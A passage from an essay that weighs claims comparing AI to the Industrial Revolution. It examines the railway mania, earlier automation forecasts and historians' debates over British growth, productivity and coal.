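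Wright (2026), in *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution*, took the statement as a reminder of the revolution's dark side, including unequal wealth, mechanised war and carbon in the atmosphere. Wright added that history, as the statement does not mention how industrialisation affected people. The economists use the revolution as Hassabis does, to measure size and speed.

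Korinek argued in the announcement that societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. If AI does spread that fast, this is a good reason to prepare early. However, the earlier technologies took decades to spread partly because firms and workers were slow to reorganise around them. If people are still slow to adapt, AI may also spread more slowly, leaving more time than Korinek fears. Amodei allows for some such delay, which is why he expects AI to match people at everything well before it has displaced even half of entry-level office workers.

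The long list of names shows that many economists think a very large change is possible enough to plan for, but not that they predict one. Daron Acemoglu signed even though he estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. The two positions are consistent because the forecast he signed is worded entirely in terms of what "may" or "could" happen. Some signatories also have ties to the industry. Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) lists the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who signed. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek had earlier written, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, of perhaps the most consequential transformation "since the Industrial Revolution". They pointed there to predictions by the leaders of AI companies, so an executive who now quotes the economists in support is partly relying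 on the industry's own predictions.

### What such stories do

Robert Shiller, an economist who won the Nobel Prize for work on asset prices, argues in *Narrative Economics* (2019) that popular stories can move the economy and that they spread like diseases. He borrows a standard model of epidemics. Let S be the share of people who have not yet caught the story, I the share who are telling it, c how contagious it is and r the rate at which tellers lose interest. The share of tellers then changes at the rate

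dI/dt = cSI − rI

The story spreads as long as cS is greater than r, and fades when too few new listeners remain. In this model, truth matters only if it makes a story more contagious or keeps people interested for longer, and Shiller thinks it often does neither. He finds that the fear of machines taking jobs has returned repeatedly since the early nineteenth century, each time with a new machine. He suggests that this fear may have deepened the Depression in the 1930s, because people who feared for their jobs put off buying things. Shiller admits that cause and effect is hard to show, since hard times also make people talk about losing their jobs.

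In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the sociologist Jens Beckert gives a different reason why such stories matter. He argues that investors in something truly new cannot calculate what it will earn, because there is no record to calculate from. Instead, they act on what he calls fictional expectations, pictures of the future that they treat as if they will come true. Such a picture need not be false, but it has to persuade investors before anyone can check it. Companies compete to shape what investors imagine because this decides who gets the money.

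In February 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on it, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of greater intelligence rises faster than exponentially. If the first claim is right, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the spending by the same factor, so if one step takes ten times the spending, two steps take a hundred times and three take a thousand. That is a sound investment only if the value of each step multiplies as well. Altman's conclusion that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon therefore depends on his claim about value, for which he gives no figures. In September he proposed a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, suggested that ten gigawatts might be enough for AI to work out how to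 cure cancer, and promised to explain the financing later.

The authors can have a commercial interest in these stories and still be sincere. Kahn calls Amodei's January essay both a heartfelt warning and "a novella-length marketing message", because Anthropic sells the careful handling of AI that Amodei recommends. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, similarly calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". These authors are probably more reliable on what their systems can do, which they see before anyone else, than on how the rest of the economy will respond.

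### The railway mania

Investors can lose money even when the story about a new technology is largely right, as happened with British railways in the 1840s. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, paid its shareholders about 9.5 percent a year. A first rush to build more lines in the 1830s looked foolish for a while and then turned out well. Investors in the 1840s could point to this precedent, and the promoters of new lines promised returns of around 10 percent.

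Railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and the summer of 1845, and Parliament passed more than 250 Acts for new lines in 1846 alone. A subscriber usually put down about a tenth of a share's price and owed the rest, which the company could demand as building went on, so people could easily buy more shares than they could pay for. Prices began to fall in late 1845, but companies kept demanding money, and construction peaked only in 1847, when it took about 7 percent of national income. People had to sell some shares to pay for others. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value, and dividends were less than half of what the promoters had promised. George Hudson, the most famous of those promoters, fell from power in 1849 after shareholders discovered that he had been paying dividends out of capital.

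Historians disagree about how foolish the investors were. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues that published traffic figures already showed there would be too few passengers and too little freight to pay for all the new lines, but that people ignored these figures out of enthusiasm for a revolutionary technology. The financial historian Gareth Campbell found that share prices were reasonable given the dividends of the next year or two, and that investors failed only to see further ahead. On either account, the success of a railway in 1830 was poor evidence that the many lines built later would be profitable.

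About a third of the authorised lines never opened, but Britain had roughly 6,000 miles of railway by 1850, three times as much as in 1843. People built something useful because they believed the story, though the believers bore most of the expense, and the trains kept running regardless of share prices. The economic historian G. R. Hawke later estimated that doing without railways in 1865 would have cost England and Wales up to about a tenth of their national income. That is a large gain from one technology, but it is a one-off rise in the level of output, 35 years after the first modern line, and falls far short of an explosion.

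### Two earlier announcements

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with machines that regulate themselves. The group said cybernation had created "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labour. They thought the new era differed from the industrial era as much as the industrial era had differed from the agricultural one. They expected that jobs would no longer provide most people with an income, so they proposed that the government guarantee one.

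American unemployment was then above 5 percent. By 1969 it had fallen to 3.5 percent, and over 8 million more people had jobs. A government commission on automation concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed the unemployment of the early 1960s mainly on weak demand. Productivity did not surge either, and its growth slowed from the early 1970s. The group was right that computers would spread through the whole economy. But like Ure and Marx in the age of steam, it wrongly treated what machines could do in the most advanced plants as a guide to what would soon happen everywhere.

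Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, announced a "fourth industrial revolution" in late 2015 and made it the theme of the Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2016. Other writers had announced a fourth industrial revolution as early as the 1940s. Schwab wrote that steam, electricity and computing had driven the first three, and that a merging of digital, physical and biological technologies would drive the next at an exponential pace. He worried about inequality and expected owners of capital and ideas to gain most. A Forum report published in January 2016 forecast a net loss of about 5 million jobs in 15 large economies by 2020. At the end of 2019, before the pandemic, American unemployment was at its lowest for fifty years, and output per hour had grown by little more than 1 percent a year over the decade.

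Neither failure proves that the present claim is wrong, since today's systems can write programs and read reports, and the computers of 1964 could do neither. But both cases count against the common argument that an impressive machine will transform the economy within a few years. They also show that a predicted revolution is hard to disprove when the forecaster doesn't say how much output will rise, and by when, because the forecaster can always say that the revolution has only just begun.

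### Other ways to describe AI

Some critics accept that AI is important but reject the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a 2010 blog post that the singularity, the point at which technology changes too fast for anyone to predict what comes next, has already happened. "We call it 'the industrial revolution'", he wrote, or the long nineteenth century, and it was over by the end of 1918. In his account, technology grew exponentially in ways that even geniuses failed to foresee, and daily life changed beyond recognition. Markets and bureaucracies also appeared, as vast inhuman systems for processing information. On this view, AI is a late product of a change that began two centuries ago. This is a useful correction to people who describe such an upheaval as entirely new, but one past singularity does not rule out another, so the forecast remains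 open.

Shalizi has since developed the idea with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. In a 2025 *Science* article, they described large AI models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Such technologies let people use what others have learned. Unlike a steam engine, which does work that muscles used to do, a library does no work itself but changes what its readers can do.

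What people expect from AI depends greatly on what they compare it to. Writing and print changed religion, government and science, yet world output per person hardly grew before 1750. If AI resembles writing, it could transform society with only a modest effect on growth for a long time. The weak point of the comparison is that AI systems, unlike books, now also act. A system that writes most of the code at an AI company is doing a programmer's job. The comparison probably fits best where people use AI to find and summarise what others know, and worst where AI works for hours by itself.

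The historian Adam Tooze distrusts all such comparisons. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and find a story with a comforting end. Anyone who compares the present to the Cold War, for example, knows that the arms race stayed under control. The comfort is stronger because nobody states it, and it hides the possibility that the situation is new. Tooze's main target is the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and he does not mention the industrial revolution. But his description fits Altman's remark about jobs very well, since everybody knows that industrial countries ended up rich. It fits the economists' statement less well, because they invoke the industrial revolution to warn that people may not have time to adapt to AI.

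Tooze's other objection is about money. A colleague of his pointed out that the American government could have cancelled the Manhattan Project without crashing the stock market, which is not true of the AI boom. Private investors have paid for much of the boom because they expect enormous profits, so many people have a reason to keep the story going. Tooze might well distrust this comparison too, but in that respect the railway promoters of 1845 are a closer precedent than the Manhattan Project.

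## Was the industrial revolution sudden?

The comparison between AI and industrialisation assumes that industrialisation brought a sudden break in economic growth. For much of the twentieth century, many historians thought Britain had experienced one in the decades after 1760. Since the 1980s, most new estimates of British output have made the change look smaller and slower, although some economic historians still argue for a real break early in the nineteenth century. Historians disagree partly because the evidence is thin, and partly because "sudden" can mean within ten years or within a hundred.

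### Where the name came from

The phrase "industrial revolution" dates to at least 1799, but it caught on among French writers in the 1820s and 1830s. Coleman (1989), in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, found that most of them were simply comparing new machines, such as those in the textile town of Rouen, with the political revolution of 1789. The economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote in 1837 that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels made it a turning point in history, ranking it with the political revolution in France and the philosophical revolution in Germany. He thought it had ended an almost feudal way of life in which country people had vegetated in comfort.

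The English were slow to adopt the term. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that foreign trade sometimes works "a complete industrial revolution", but in later editions he softened this to "a sort of industrial revolution". The phrase became common only after 1884, when the lectures of Arnold Toynbee, a religious social reformer at Oxford, were published posthumously. Toynbee too described machines sweeping away a rural and medieval England at the end of the eighteenth century.

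The idea of a break came from an analogy with politics, long before anyone had good estimates of output. It was also useful in later political arguments. *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* describes how supporters of free trade in early twentieth-century Britain relied on a history in which growth had been slow before 1760 and free trade had then freed the economy. By the 1980s, according to Coleman, politicians on the right were celebrating the industrial revolution as a triumph of private enterprise. The break may still have been real, but people's belief in it had little to do with measurement.

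### Estimating output before official statistics

British governments did not publish national income figures until the twentieth century, so historians have to reconstruct earlier output from records kept for other purposes. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) is the fullest attempt, and *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) describes its sources.

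They estimated farm output by multiplying the area under each crop by its yield per acre. The yields come from the accounts of medieval manors up to 1492, from inventories of dead farmers' goods between 1553 and 1720, and from farm account books after that. For industry, they used records such as export figures for woollen cloth, the number of blast furnaces at work and the number of book titles in print. They then combined the sectors, weighting each by its share of total output. To get these weights, they started from a detailed table of the economy in 1841 and worked backwards using output and prices.

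The historians filled gaps in the records with assumptions. For the sixty years between the manor accounts and the inventories, they estimated farm output from what people would probably have bought at the prices and wages of the time. They also assumed that housing and domestic service grew exactly as fast as the population, which rules out any rise in output per person in those sectors. Small differences between such estimates therefore mean little, especially for the earlier centuries.

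### Why the weight of cotton matters

Cotton output grew by 7.6 percent a year between 1760 and 1800, increasing more than eighteenfold. Linen output grew by only 1.4 percent a year over the same period, and leather by 0.6 percent. Any estimate of growth for industry as a whole therefore depends heavily on the weight given to cotton.

Suppose that cotton and iron make up a tenth of industrial output and grow by 7 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. Total industrial output then grows by 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.6 percent a year. A historian who gives cotton and iron twice their proper weight would get 2.2 percent. Over seventy years, output triples at the first rate and grows to 4.6 times its original level at the second.

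The economist Walther Hoffmann made roughly this mistake in an index that historians used for decades. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2011) explains that Hoffmann had figures for industries that produced 56 percent of industrial output, and he scaled up all their weights to total 100 percent. This nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, even though most of the missing industries grew slowly. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley independently noticed the problem and corrected it by scaling up only the industries other than cotton and iron.

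In *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982), Harley calculated that industry had grown about a third more slowly than existing estimates implied. Historians work backwards from nineteenth-century figures, so slower growth means a higher starting point. Harley concluded that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century had been nearly twice as high as people had thought.

Crafts revised the standard figures for the whole economy, which came from *British Economic Growth* (1962) by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole. One problem with those figures was a price index that made trade and transport appear to grow implausibly fast after 1800. Crafts assumed instead that commerce had grown in line with national income, which is more plausible but still an assumption. Joel Mokyr sets the two series side by side in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*.

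| Growth of national income per person, per year | Deane and Cole | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44% | 0.30% |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52% | 0.17% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61% | 0.52% |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98% | 1.98% |

Income per person almost doubled between 1760 and 1830 on Deane and Cole's figures, but rose by 25 percent on Crafts's. Growth then reaches almost 2 percent a year in both series, so the revision mostly delays the acceleration by a generation rather than removing it. Crafts and Harley (1992) defended the lower figures in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, but still thought Britain had gone through a genuine industrial revolution, visible in the structure of its economy and society.

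Critics replied that Crafts and Harley had mostly rearranged old data. Javier Cuenca argued that cotton prices had fallen faster after 1770 than they allowed, which would mean that the same sales represented more cloth. His correction raises the growth of total output between 1760 and 1801 from 1 percent a year to about 1.4 percent. Because the population grew by about 40 percent in those years, this small change raises the total increase in output per person from about 6 percent to 25 percent. Crafts and Harley objected that Cuenca's prices implied cotton was a far larger part of industry in 1770 than anyone had supposed.

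Data on wages, rents and returns on capital support the lower figures. If an economy gets more output from the same inputs, the people who supply those inputs can be paid more, so these payments must on average rise faster than prices. *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British Industrial Revolution* used this relationship to estimate total factor productivity from 1770 to 1860 without relying on the disputed output series. It found that productivity grew relatively slowly, with a modest acceleration after 1800.

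### How a fast-growing industry changes a slow economy

Mokyr shows why a sudden change in one industry need not appear in national output. In his example, a modern sector starts at 10 percent of output and grows by 4 percent a year, while a traditional sector produces the rest and grows by 1 percent. The whole economy grows by 1.3 percent at first. The modern sector is about a fifth of the economy after thirty years and a third after fifty. The two sectors become equal in size only after about 75 years, when total growth reaches 2.5 percent.

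The economy in this example accelerates smoothly because the faster-growing sector becomes a larger share of it, even though neither sector's own growth speeds up. Mokyr thinks these numbers fit the British record rather well, and that nobody should expect large effects on the whole economy before about 1830. The example also shows that slow growth in the total is poor evidence against a sudden change in technology, because cotton spinning could have changed completely within twenty years and hardly affected the average.

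### Growth before 1700

Broadberry and colleagues found that English output per person doubled between 1270 and 1700, before there were any steam-powered factories. Broadberry puts average growth at 0.13 percent a year from the Domesday survey of 1086 to 1700, and at 0.48 percent from 1700 to 1870. The second figure is well below the 0.7 percent average that the Crafts column in the table implies for the same 170 years.

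Most of the early growth in output per person came in two bursts, one after the Black Death of 1348 and one after the Civil War of the 1640s. In the first, plague killed so many people that each survivor had more land and tools, so output fell by less than the population. In the second, the population declined slightly. Neither kind of growth can last long. In the first half of the nineteenth century, output per person grew a little more slowly than in either burst, but the population was growing very fast.

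Broadberry adds that Britain got ahead of other countries largely because its economy seldom shrank. Suppose output per person rises by 2 percent in good years and falls by 2 percent in bad ones. If good and bad years are equally common, output per person stays about the same over time. If only one year in four is bad, it grows by about 1 percent a year on average, even though the good years are no better. On this view, much of the change around 1700 was that Britain lost its earlier gains less often.

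Other researchers see less growth in the Middle Ages. Crafts and Mills applied statistical tests to annual estimates of output from 1270 to 1913 in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (2016). They found no upward trend in output per person before the 1660s, then two significant accelerations, one before the industrial revolution and one after it. A long plateau with a jump at one end can look like slow, steady growth or no growth, depending on how one fits a line to it.

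### Productivity in England since 1250

Output per person is a poor measure of technology if a plague can raise it. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) therefore estimates productivity itself in England from 1250 to 1870. It relies mainly on wages and population, which are among the best-recorded facts about the English economy over that period.

Their method starts from a Malthusian economy, where each additional worker on the same land produces and earns less. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the English population and real wages rose steeply. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had risen in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages started to rise above their earlier levels for the same population size,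 which suggests that productivity had begun to grow.

In its simplest form the model is

log W = constant + log A − α log L

where W is the real wage, A is productivity and L is the number of workers. The number α measures how sharply wages fall as more people work the same land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death, which cut the population for reasons that had nothing to do with the economy. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages down. This gave a value of 0.7, which means that halving the number of workers raises wages by about 62 percent. The model treats lasting changes in wages that population cannot explain as changes in productivity.

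The full model adds population growth that responds to income, with plagues as random shocks. Capital also contributes to output, and the authors infer its amount from interest rates before 1760 and take it from existing estimates afterwards. The importance of land can change from 1760, and they use land rents to measure that change. If land had remained as essential, rents should have soared as people and machines multiplied on a fixed area, but rents rose only modestly. The authors conclude that land mattered much less by the end of the period, mainly because coal had begun to replace fodder and firewood as a source of energy. One percent more land would have raised output by 0.54 percent before 1760, but by only 0.29 percent by 1860.

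They found no productivity growth before 1600. Productivity then grew by 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and by 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Compounded, it rose about 49 percent over the first period, which lasted two centuries, and about 28 percent over the second, which lasted fifty years.

The 95 percent ranges for these estimates are wide, at 1 to 4 percent a decade for the middle period and 3 to 8 percent for the last one. Growth most likely began in 1600, but the simple version of the model still gives about a one in four chance that it began after 1680. The later break is fixed in advance at 1810, as a marker for the industrial revolution, and the model estimates only its size. The results can therefore show that productivity grew faster after 1810 than before, but not that the change happened quickly.

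An early start makes it harder to credit Britain's growth to the constitutional settlement of 1688, which some economists regard as its foundation. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the early start fits the Marxist view that economic change drove political change. But the order of events supports that view only weakly, since something else could have caused both changes.

### Land, population and the size of the break

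In this account, output accelerated during the industrial revolution mostly because land became less important. If the population doubles, productivity must rise by about 45 percent to keep wages from falling when land has its old importance of 0.54, but by only 22 percent when land's importance is 0.29. England's population grew very fast after 1760 and wages did not collapse, so an economist who ignores the change in land's role has to assume an enormous rise in productivity.

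When Bouscasse and colleagues held land's role constant, they estimated productivity growth of 16 percent per decade after 1810, enough to more than double productivity in fifty years. They acknowledge that one could count all of this as productivity growth, since steam power was itself a new technology. The choice of whether to hold land's role constant has affected the size of the measured break more than any new archival discovery. It also explains why the estimates changed so much before publication.

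| Version | Growth per decade from 1600 | Growth per decade in the industrial revolution | Gain over fifty years at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4% | 18%, after 1810 | 129% |
| November 2022 | 3% | 4%, after 1760 | 22% |
| March 2023 | 3% | 6%, after 1770 | 34% |
| Published, 2025 | 2% | 5%, after 1810 | 28% |

In the June 2021 version of their paper, Bouscasse and colleagues based their main estimate on land and labour alone and kept land's importance fixed. They concluded that the industrial revolution had been revolutionary, and that Deane and Cole were closer to the truth than Crafts and Harley. In their slides from November 2022, the falling importance of land explained most of the faster growth after 1760. Their March 2023 version took the same approach and also included capital in the model. They have therefore replaced the 2021 figure that suggested a dramatic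 break, but their finding that growth began around 1600 did not change in any revision.

The revisions weaken the first step of the argument about AI and support the second. Productivity in the narrow sense rose only gradually, but the economy became much less dependent on an input that nobody could increase.

Bouscasse and colleagues also use their model to explain why real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 although productivity was growing. They attribute the fall to rapid population growth, whereas Engels blamed the owners of capital for taking the gains. Historians still dispute how much each cause mattered.

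Yet they also found that population responded to income very slowly. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half of its losses. Modest productivity growth could therefore keep wages well above subsistence for hundreds of years, so even a Malthusian economy could have long periods of prosperity before industrialisation, such as the golden age of Holland.

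### The case for a real break

Gregory Clark, an economic historian, is the best-known defender of a sharp break. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark (2014) says that efficiency growth in England rose from close to zero to close to 1 percent a year, apparently within fifty years of 1800. In a later chapter with the same title, Clark (2024) dates the arrival of modern growth rates to 1860 and adds that greater efficiency led people to invest more, which raised income per person further.

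Clark's disagreement with Bouscasse and colleagues is smaller than it sounds. Their estimate of growth before 1800, 0.2 percent a year, is also close to zero, although it adds up over two centuries. For the period after 1800, Clark's figure is twice their 0.5 percent, but below the 1.5 percent a year that their model gives when land's role stays fixed. Clark also calls the change quick only compared with the whole of human history, a standard by which fifty years is very short.

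Clark's evidence for the centuries before 1800 is weaker. In his long series of English productivity, the economy was no more efficient in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, which is hard to believe. Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of the problem to an error in the 2010 version that produced a false drop of about 22 percent between the 1540s and the 1550s. Clark later corrected the error. He had himself remarked that the swings in his series were inexplicable unless they were measurement errors.

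In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990), Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson also defended the idea of a revolution, arguing that national totals miss much of what changed. They began with errors in the data. Crafts had relied on tables of occupations whose compiler warned that the figures for large groups could be wrong by as much as 60 percent. The tables came mainly from burial records, which rarely give the occupations of women and children, although both were a vital part of the new industrial workforce. Early versions of the spinning jenny even suited children aged nine to twelve better than adults, because of the posture the machine required.

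Growth in some places was also much faster than national totals suggest. British output of woollen cloth rose by about 150 percent over the eighteenth century, which looks unremarkable, but Yorkshire's share of it rose from around 20 percent to around 60 percent. Yorkshire's output must have grown to about seven and a half times its earlier level, while output in the rest of the country rose by only about a quarter. Changes in credit, marketing and the organisation of work in Yorkshire made this possible.

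Berg and Hudson also doubted that Britain's economy was divided into separate modern and traditional sectors. Cotton manufacturers often spun yarn by steam in a factory and then sent it to hand weavers who worked at home. Woollen workers in Yorkshire pooled their money to build shared mills. This counts against Crafts's picture of cotton as a modern industry surrounded by unchanging trades. The economist Peter Temin supported them with trade figures, which show that Britain also exported glass, pottery, buttons, soap and many other goods that it could hardly have sold abroad if only cotton and iron had improved.

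Berg and Hudson were probably right that the totals understate the change, since such statistics handle new products badly and miss many small firms. But their evidence doesn't show by how much. Yorkshire's gains came partly at the expense of other districts, and employing more women and children raises output without necessarily raising productivity. Berg and Hudson also argued that an industrial revolution and rapid economic growth are different things. Someone who accepts that can still call the period a revolution, but can no longer use it as an example of a sudden rise in growth.

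### A decade, a lifetime and a millennium

The British figures show no single decade in which growth took off. Average income rose by about 5 percent per decade between 1800 and 1830 on Crafts's estimate, and by only 17 percent on Deane and Cole's higher one. An economy growing explosively, at 30 percent a year, would become almost fourteen times as large in a decade.

The change was obvious within a lifetime, at least in some places. In the eighty years or so after 1780, the population nearly tripled and farming's share of output fell from just under half to just under a fifth (Clark, 2004, *The British Industrial Revolution, 1760-1860*). The Scottish merchant Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that the progress of manufactures over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". Someone who spent those years in Manchester would probably have agreed, but much of southern England had few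 factories and changed far less over the same period.

Over a millennium, the break is hard to deny. On Broadberry's figures, output per person grew by a factor of 2.2 in the more than six hundred years from 1086 to 1700, and by slightly more than that in the next 170 years. The later gains also came while the population was growing rapidly, a combination that had never lasted so long before. Faster growth has since continued for another century and a half.

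The industrial revolution is good evidence that an economy's growth rate can rise and stay higher, but it provides no evidence that this can happen within ten years. In Britain the change took about fifty years even on Clark's account, and more than two centuries if growth began in 1600.

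## What removed the limits on growth in Britain

Bouscasse and colleagues think coal was the main reason land became less important to the British economy. Land had supplied food, fibre and fuel, and coal mainly replaced the fuel. This is a reason to doubt the stronger claim, common among people who compare AI with industrialisation, that a single technology, coal-fired steam, removed the limit on growth.

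### Land as food, fibre and fuel

Before people burned much coal, almost everything they used came from plants. Fields fed people and the horses and oxen that did the heaviest work, sheep and flax supplied cloth, and woodland supplied timber, firewood and charcoal for smelting ore. Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, calls this an organic economy. In a shorter article for VoxEU, he explains why Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo expected growth in such an economy to stop. Land was fixed, even as the number of workers and tools rose. To get more wool, farmers had to give up grain fields or plough worse land. Growth would therefore eventually lower wages and profits until it stopped.

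Coal offered a way around the limited supply of land because it is the remains of plants that grew hundreds of millions of years ago, and a mine takes up very little land. Wrigley estimated how much land coal saved by assuming that an acre of managed woodland yields as much heat each year as a ton of coal.

| Date | Coal's share of energy used | Woodland needed to replace coal | Share of the country's land |
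|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 50% | 2–3 million acres | 6–9% |
| 1750 | 61% | 4.3 million acres | 13% |
| 1800 | 79% | 11.2 million acres | 35% |
| 1850 | 92% | 48.1 million acres | 150% |

In a later book, *The Path to Sustained Growth* (2016), Wrigley estimated that all the plants in early modern England and Wales might in theory have captured as much energy each year as 56 million tons of coal contain, and that the practical limit was far lower. By the 1850s, miners there dug up about 65 million tons of coal a year.

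The acreage figures are rough. Warde (2025), in *The rise of coal*, calculates that replacing coal with wood in 1800 would have taken all the land in England, about three times Wrigley's figure. On either estimate, the British economy of 1850 could not have run on wood.

But the table also shows that coal took over slowly. It already supplied half of all energy in 1700, and Warde finds that it overtook firewood in the 1660s and 1670s. Firewood had not run out, and its supply kept growing slowly until the middle of the eighteenth century. But coal was cheaper for anyone who lived near a mine or a port, because a miner could cut more fuel in an hour than a woodcutter and coal did not need months of drying. Coal use per head rose by about 1.3 percent a year from Tudor to Victorian times, at much the same pace in each half-century. Such a steady rise cannot by itself explain why the economy grew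 faster after 1800.

Wrigley thinks coal was necessary but not sufficient for the industrial revolution, and that it mattered mainly because it allowed growth to continue, not because it started growth. For a long time coal provided only heat, while people, animals, wind and water still did all the work of moving things. The steam engine allowed coal to do this work too, but steam became the main source of power in British manufacturing only in the second quarter of the nineteenth century.

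Better farming did much more than coal to relieve the shortage of food. Between the late sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries, farmers raised wheat output per acre by about 170 percent, partly by growing clover and similar crops that enrich the soil and partly by leaving less land fallow. The number of farm workers hardly changed from 1600 to 1800, although the population doubled and the number of people working outside farming roughly quadrupled. Britain still grew roughly 90 percent of its own food in 1800. Wrigley doubts that the industrial revolution would have happened without these gains. Coal contributed to them only in small ways, such as fuel for burning lime to improve acid soils.

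### Coalfields and cities

Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, tested the importance of coal using the populations of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900. They measured the distance from each city to the nearest of 124 major coalfields, and asked whether being close to coal began to matter once people had machines that needed it. In simplified form, their equation is

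log(population) = city + year + β × log(closeness to coal) × after

The city term accounts for places such as London that were always large, and the year term accounts for the general growth of cities. "After" is 0 for years up to a chosen date, such as 1750, and 1 for later years, so β measures the additional effect of being close to coal after that date. The full equation also accounts for rivers, coasts, climate, crops and changing national borders.

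People may also have opened mines near cities that were already growing, so that growth led to mining rather than the reverse. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore repeated the analysis using the distance to rocks from the Carboniferous period, when much of Europe's coal formed, because a city's growth could not have affected where those rocks are.

One study found that being close to coal made no measurable difference to city size before 1750. After that, cities near coalfields grew faster, and the effect accounts for about 60 percent of these cities' population growth between 1750 and 1900. The effect appeared later outside the United Kingdom.

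The timing fits the history of the machines. People had long used coal to heat homes and brew beer, but not to smelt much iron or drive machinery. In 1709 Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, a purified form of coal, but the method spread only in the second half of the century. James Watt's improved steam engine came into commercial use in 1776. The new ironworks and engines needed a great deal of coal, and Wrigley notes that carrying it ten miles by road was thought to double its price, so it paid to build near a mine. *Fickle Fossils* (Roehrkasten and Wolf, 2025) describes how Europe's coal regions have since lost this advantage and fallen behind.

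The 60 percent figure is better evidence of where industry grew than of how much new industry coal created. If a cloth-maker closed a workshop in Norwich and opened one in Leeds, nearer the coal, the gap between the two cities would widen even though Europe made no more cloth. A comparison between cities cannot easily separate such moves from new growth. Fernihough and O'Rourke also point out that they measured population, not income.

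Some economic historians think Britain could have managed without its coal. Gregory Clark and David Jacks calculated in 2007 that importing Baltic timber instead would have cost at most 4 percent of GDP in the 1860s. Fuel was a small part of the cost of cotton cloth, and people would have used less fuel if it had been more expensive. Both points are reasonable, but growing the timber would have required a great deal of land. Wrigley assumed that it took an acre of managed forest to replace each ton of coal produced in a year. At that rate, replacing British coal output in the 1850s would have taken 74 million acres, about two thirds of the area of Sweden. The case for managing without coal is much more convincing for 1800 than for 1860, which again suggests that coal did more to sustain growth than to start it.

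### High wages and cheap energy

Other countries had coal too, so coal alone does not explain why people in Britain invented the machines that burned it. Allen (2011), in *Why the industrial revolution was British*, argues that they did so because British wages were very high by international standards and British energy was very cheap. Suppose a machine replaces one worker and burns a ton of coal a week. If the worker costs 10 shillings a week and the coal costs 5, the owner saves 5 shillings a week towards the price of the machine. If the two costs are reversed, the owner loses 5 shillings a week by using the machine, so nobody has a reason to invent it.

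The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine, returned 38 percent a year on its cost in England and 2.5 percent in France, but lost money in India. In his article for VoxEU, he gives a similar example about fuel. English kilns let most of their heat escape, which made sense because energy was cheap in England. In China, where energy was expensive, people built rows of connected chambers so that hot air from one could heat the next.

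The historian Jane Humphries objects that the high wages Allen describes were mostly men's. The jenny replaced hand spinners, who were women and children, and when Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected records of spinners' pay, they found that few earned as much as Allen had assumed. On her account, mill owners built factories partly because they could staff them with low-paid women and children. Allen replies that British women and children also lived well compared with those in other countries, and his theory does depend on such comparisons. But it is harder for him to explain why, within England, industry grew most in counties where wages had been low in the 1760s and where many people had mechanical skills, as Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda found in 2023.

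### Useful knowledge

Mokyr accepts that prices influence what people try to invent, and calls scarcity a "steering mechanism", but he doubts that either explains why people invent so much. He thinks invention increased because educated Europeans came to believe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that studying nature could improve production. They wrote to one another, published descriptions of crafts, and founded societies where scientists met manufacturers. Inventors had often found things that worked without knowing why, which made their inventions hard to improve. With a better understanding of air pressure or heat, one invention could lead to the next.

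Mokyr's explanation is harder to test than one about coal, but in 2015 the economists Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer tested it in France. They counted each city's subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century work on science and crafts. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster after 1750 but not before, the same pattern Fernihough and O'Rourke found for coal.

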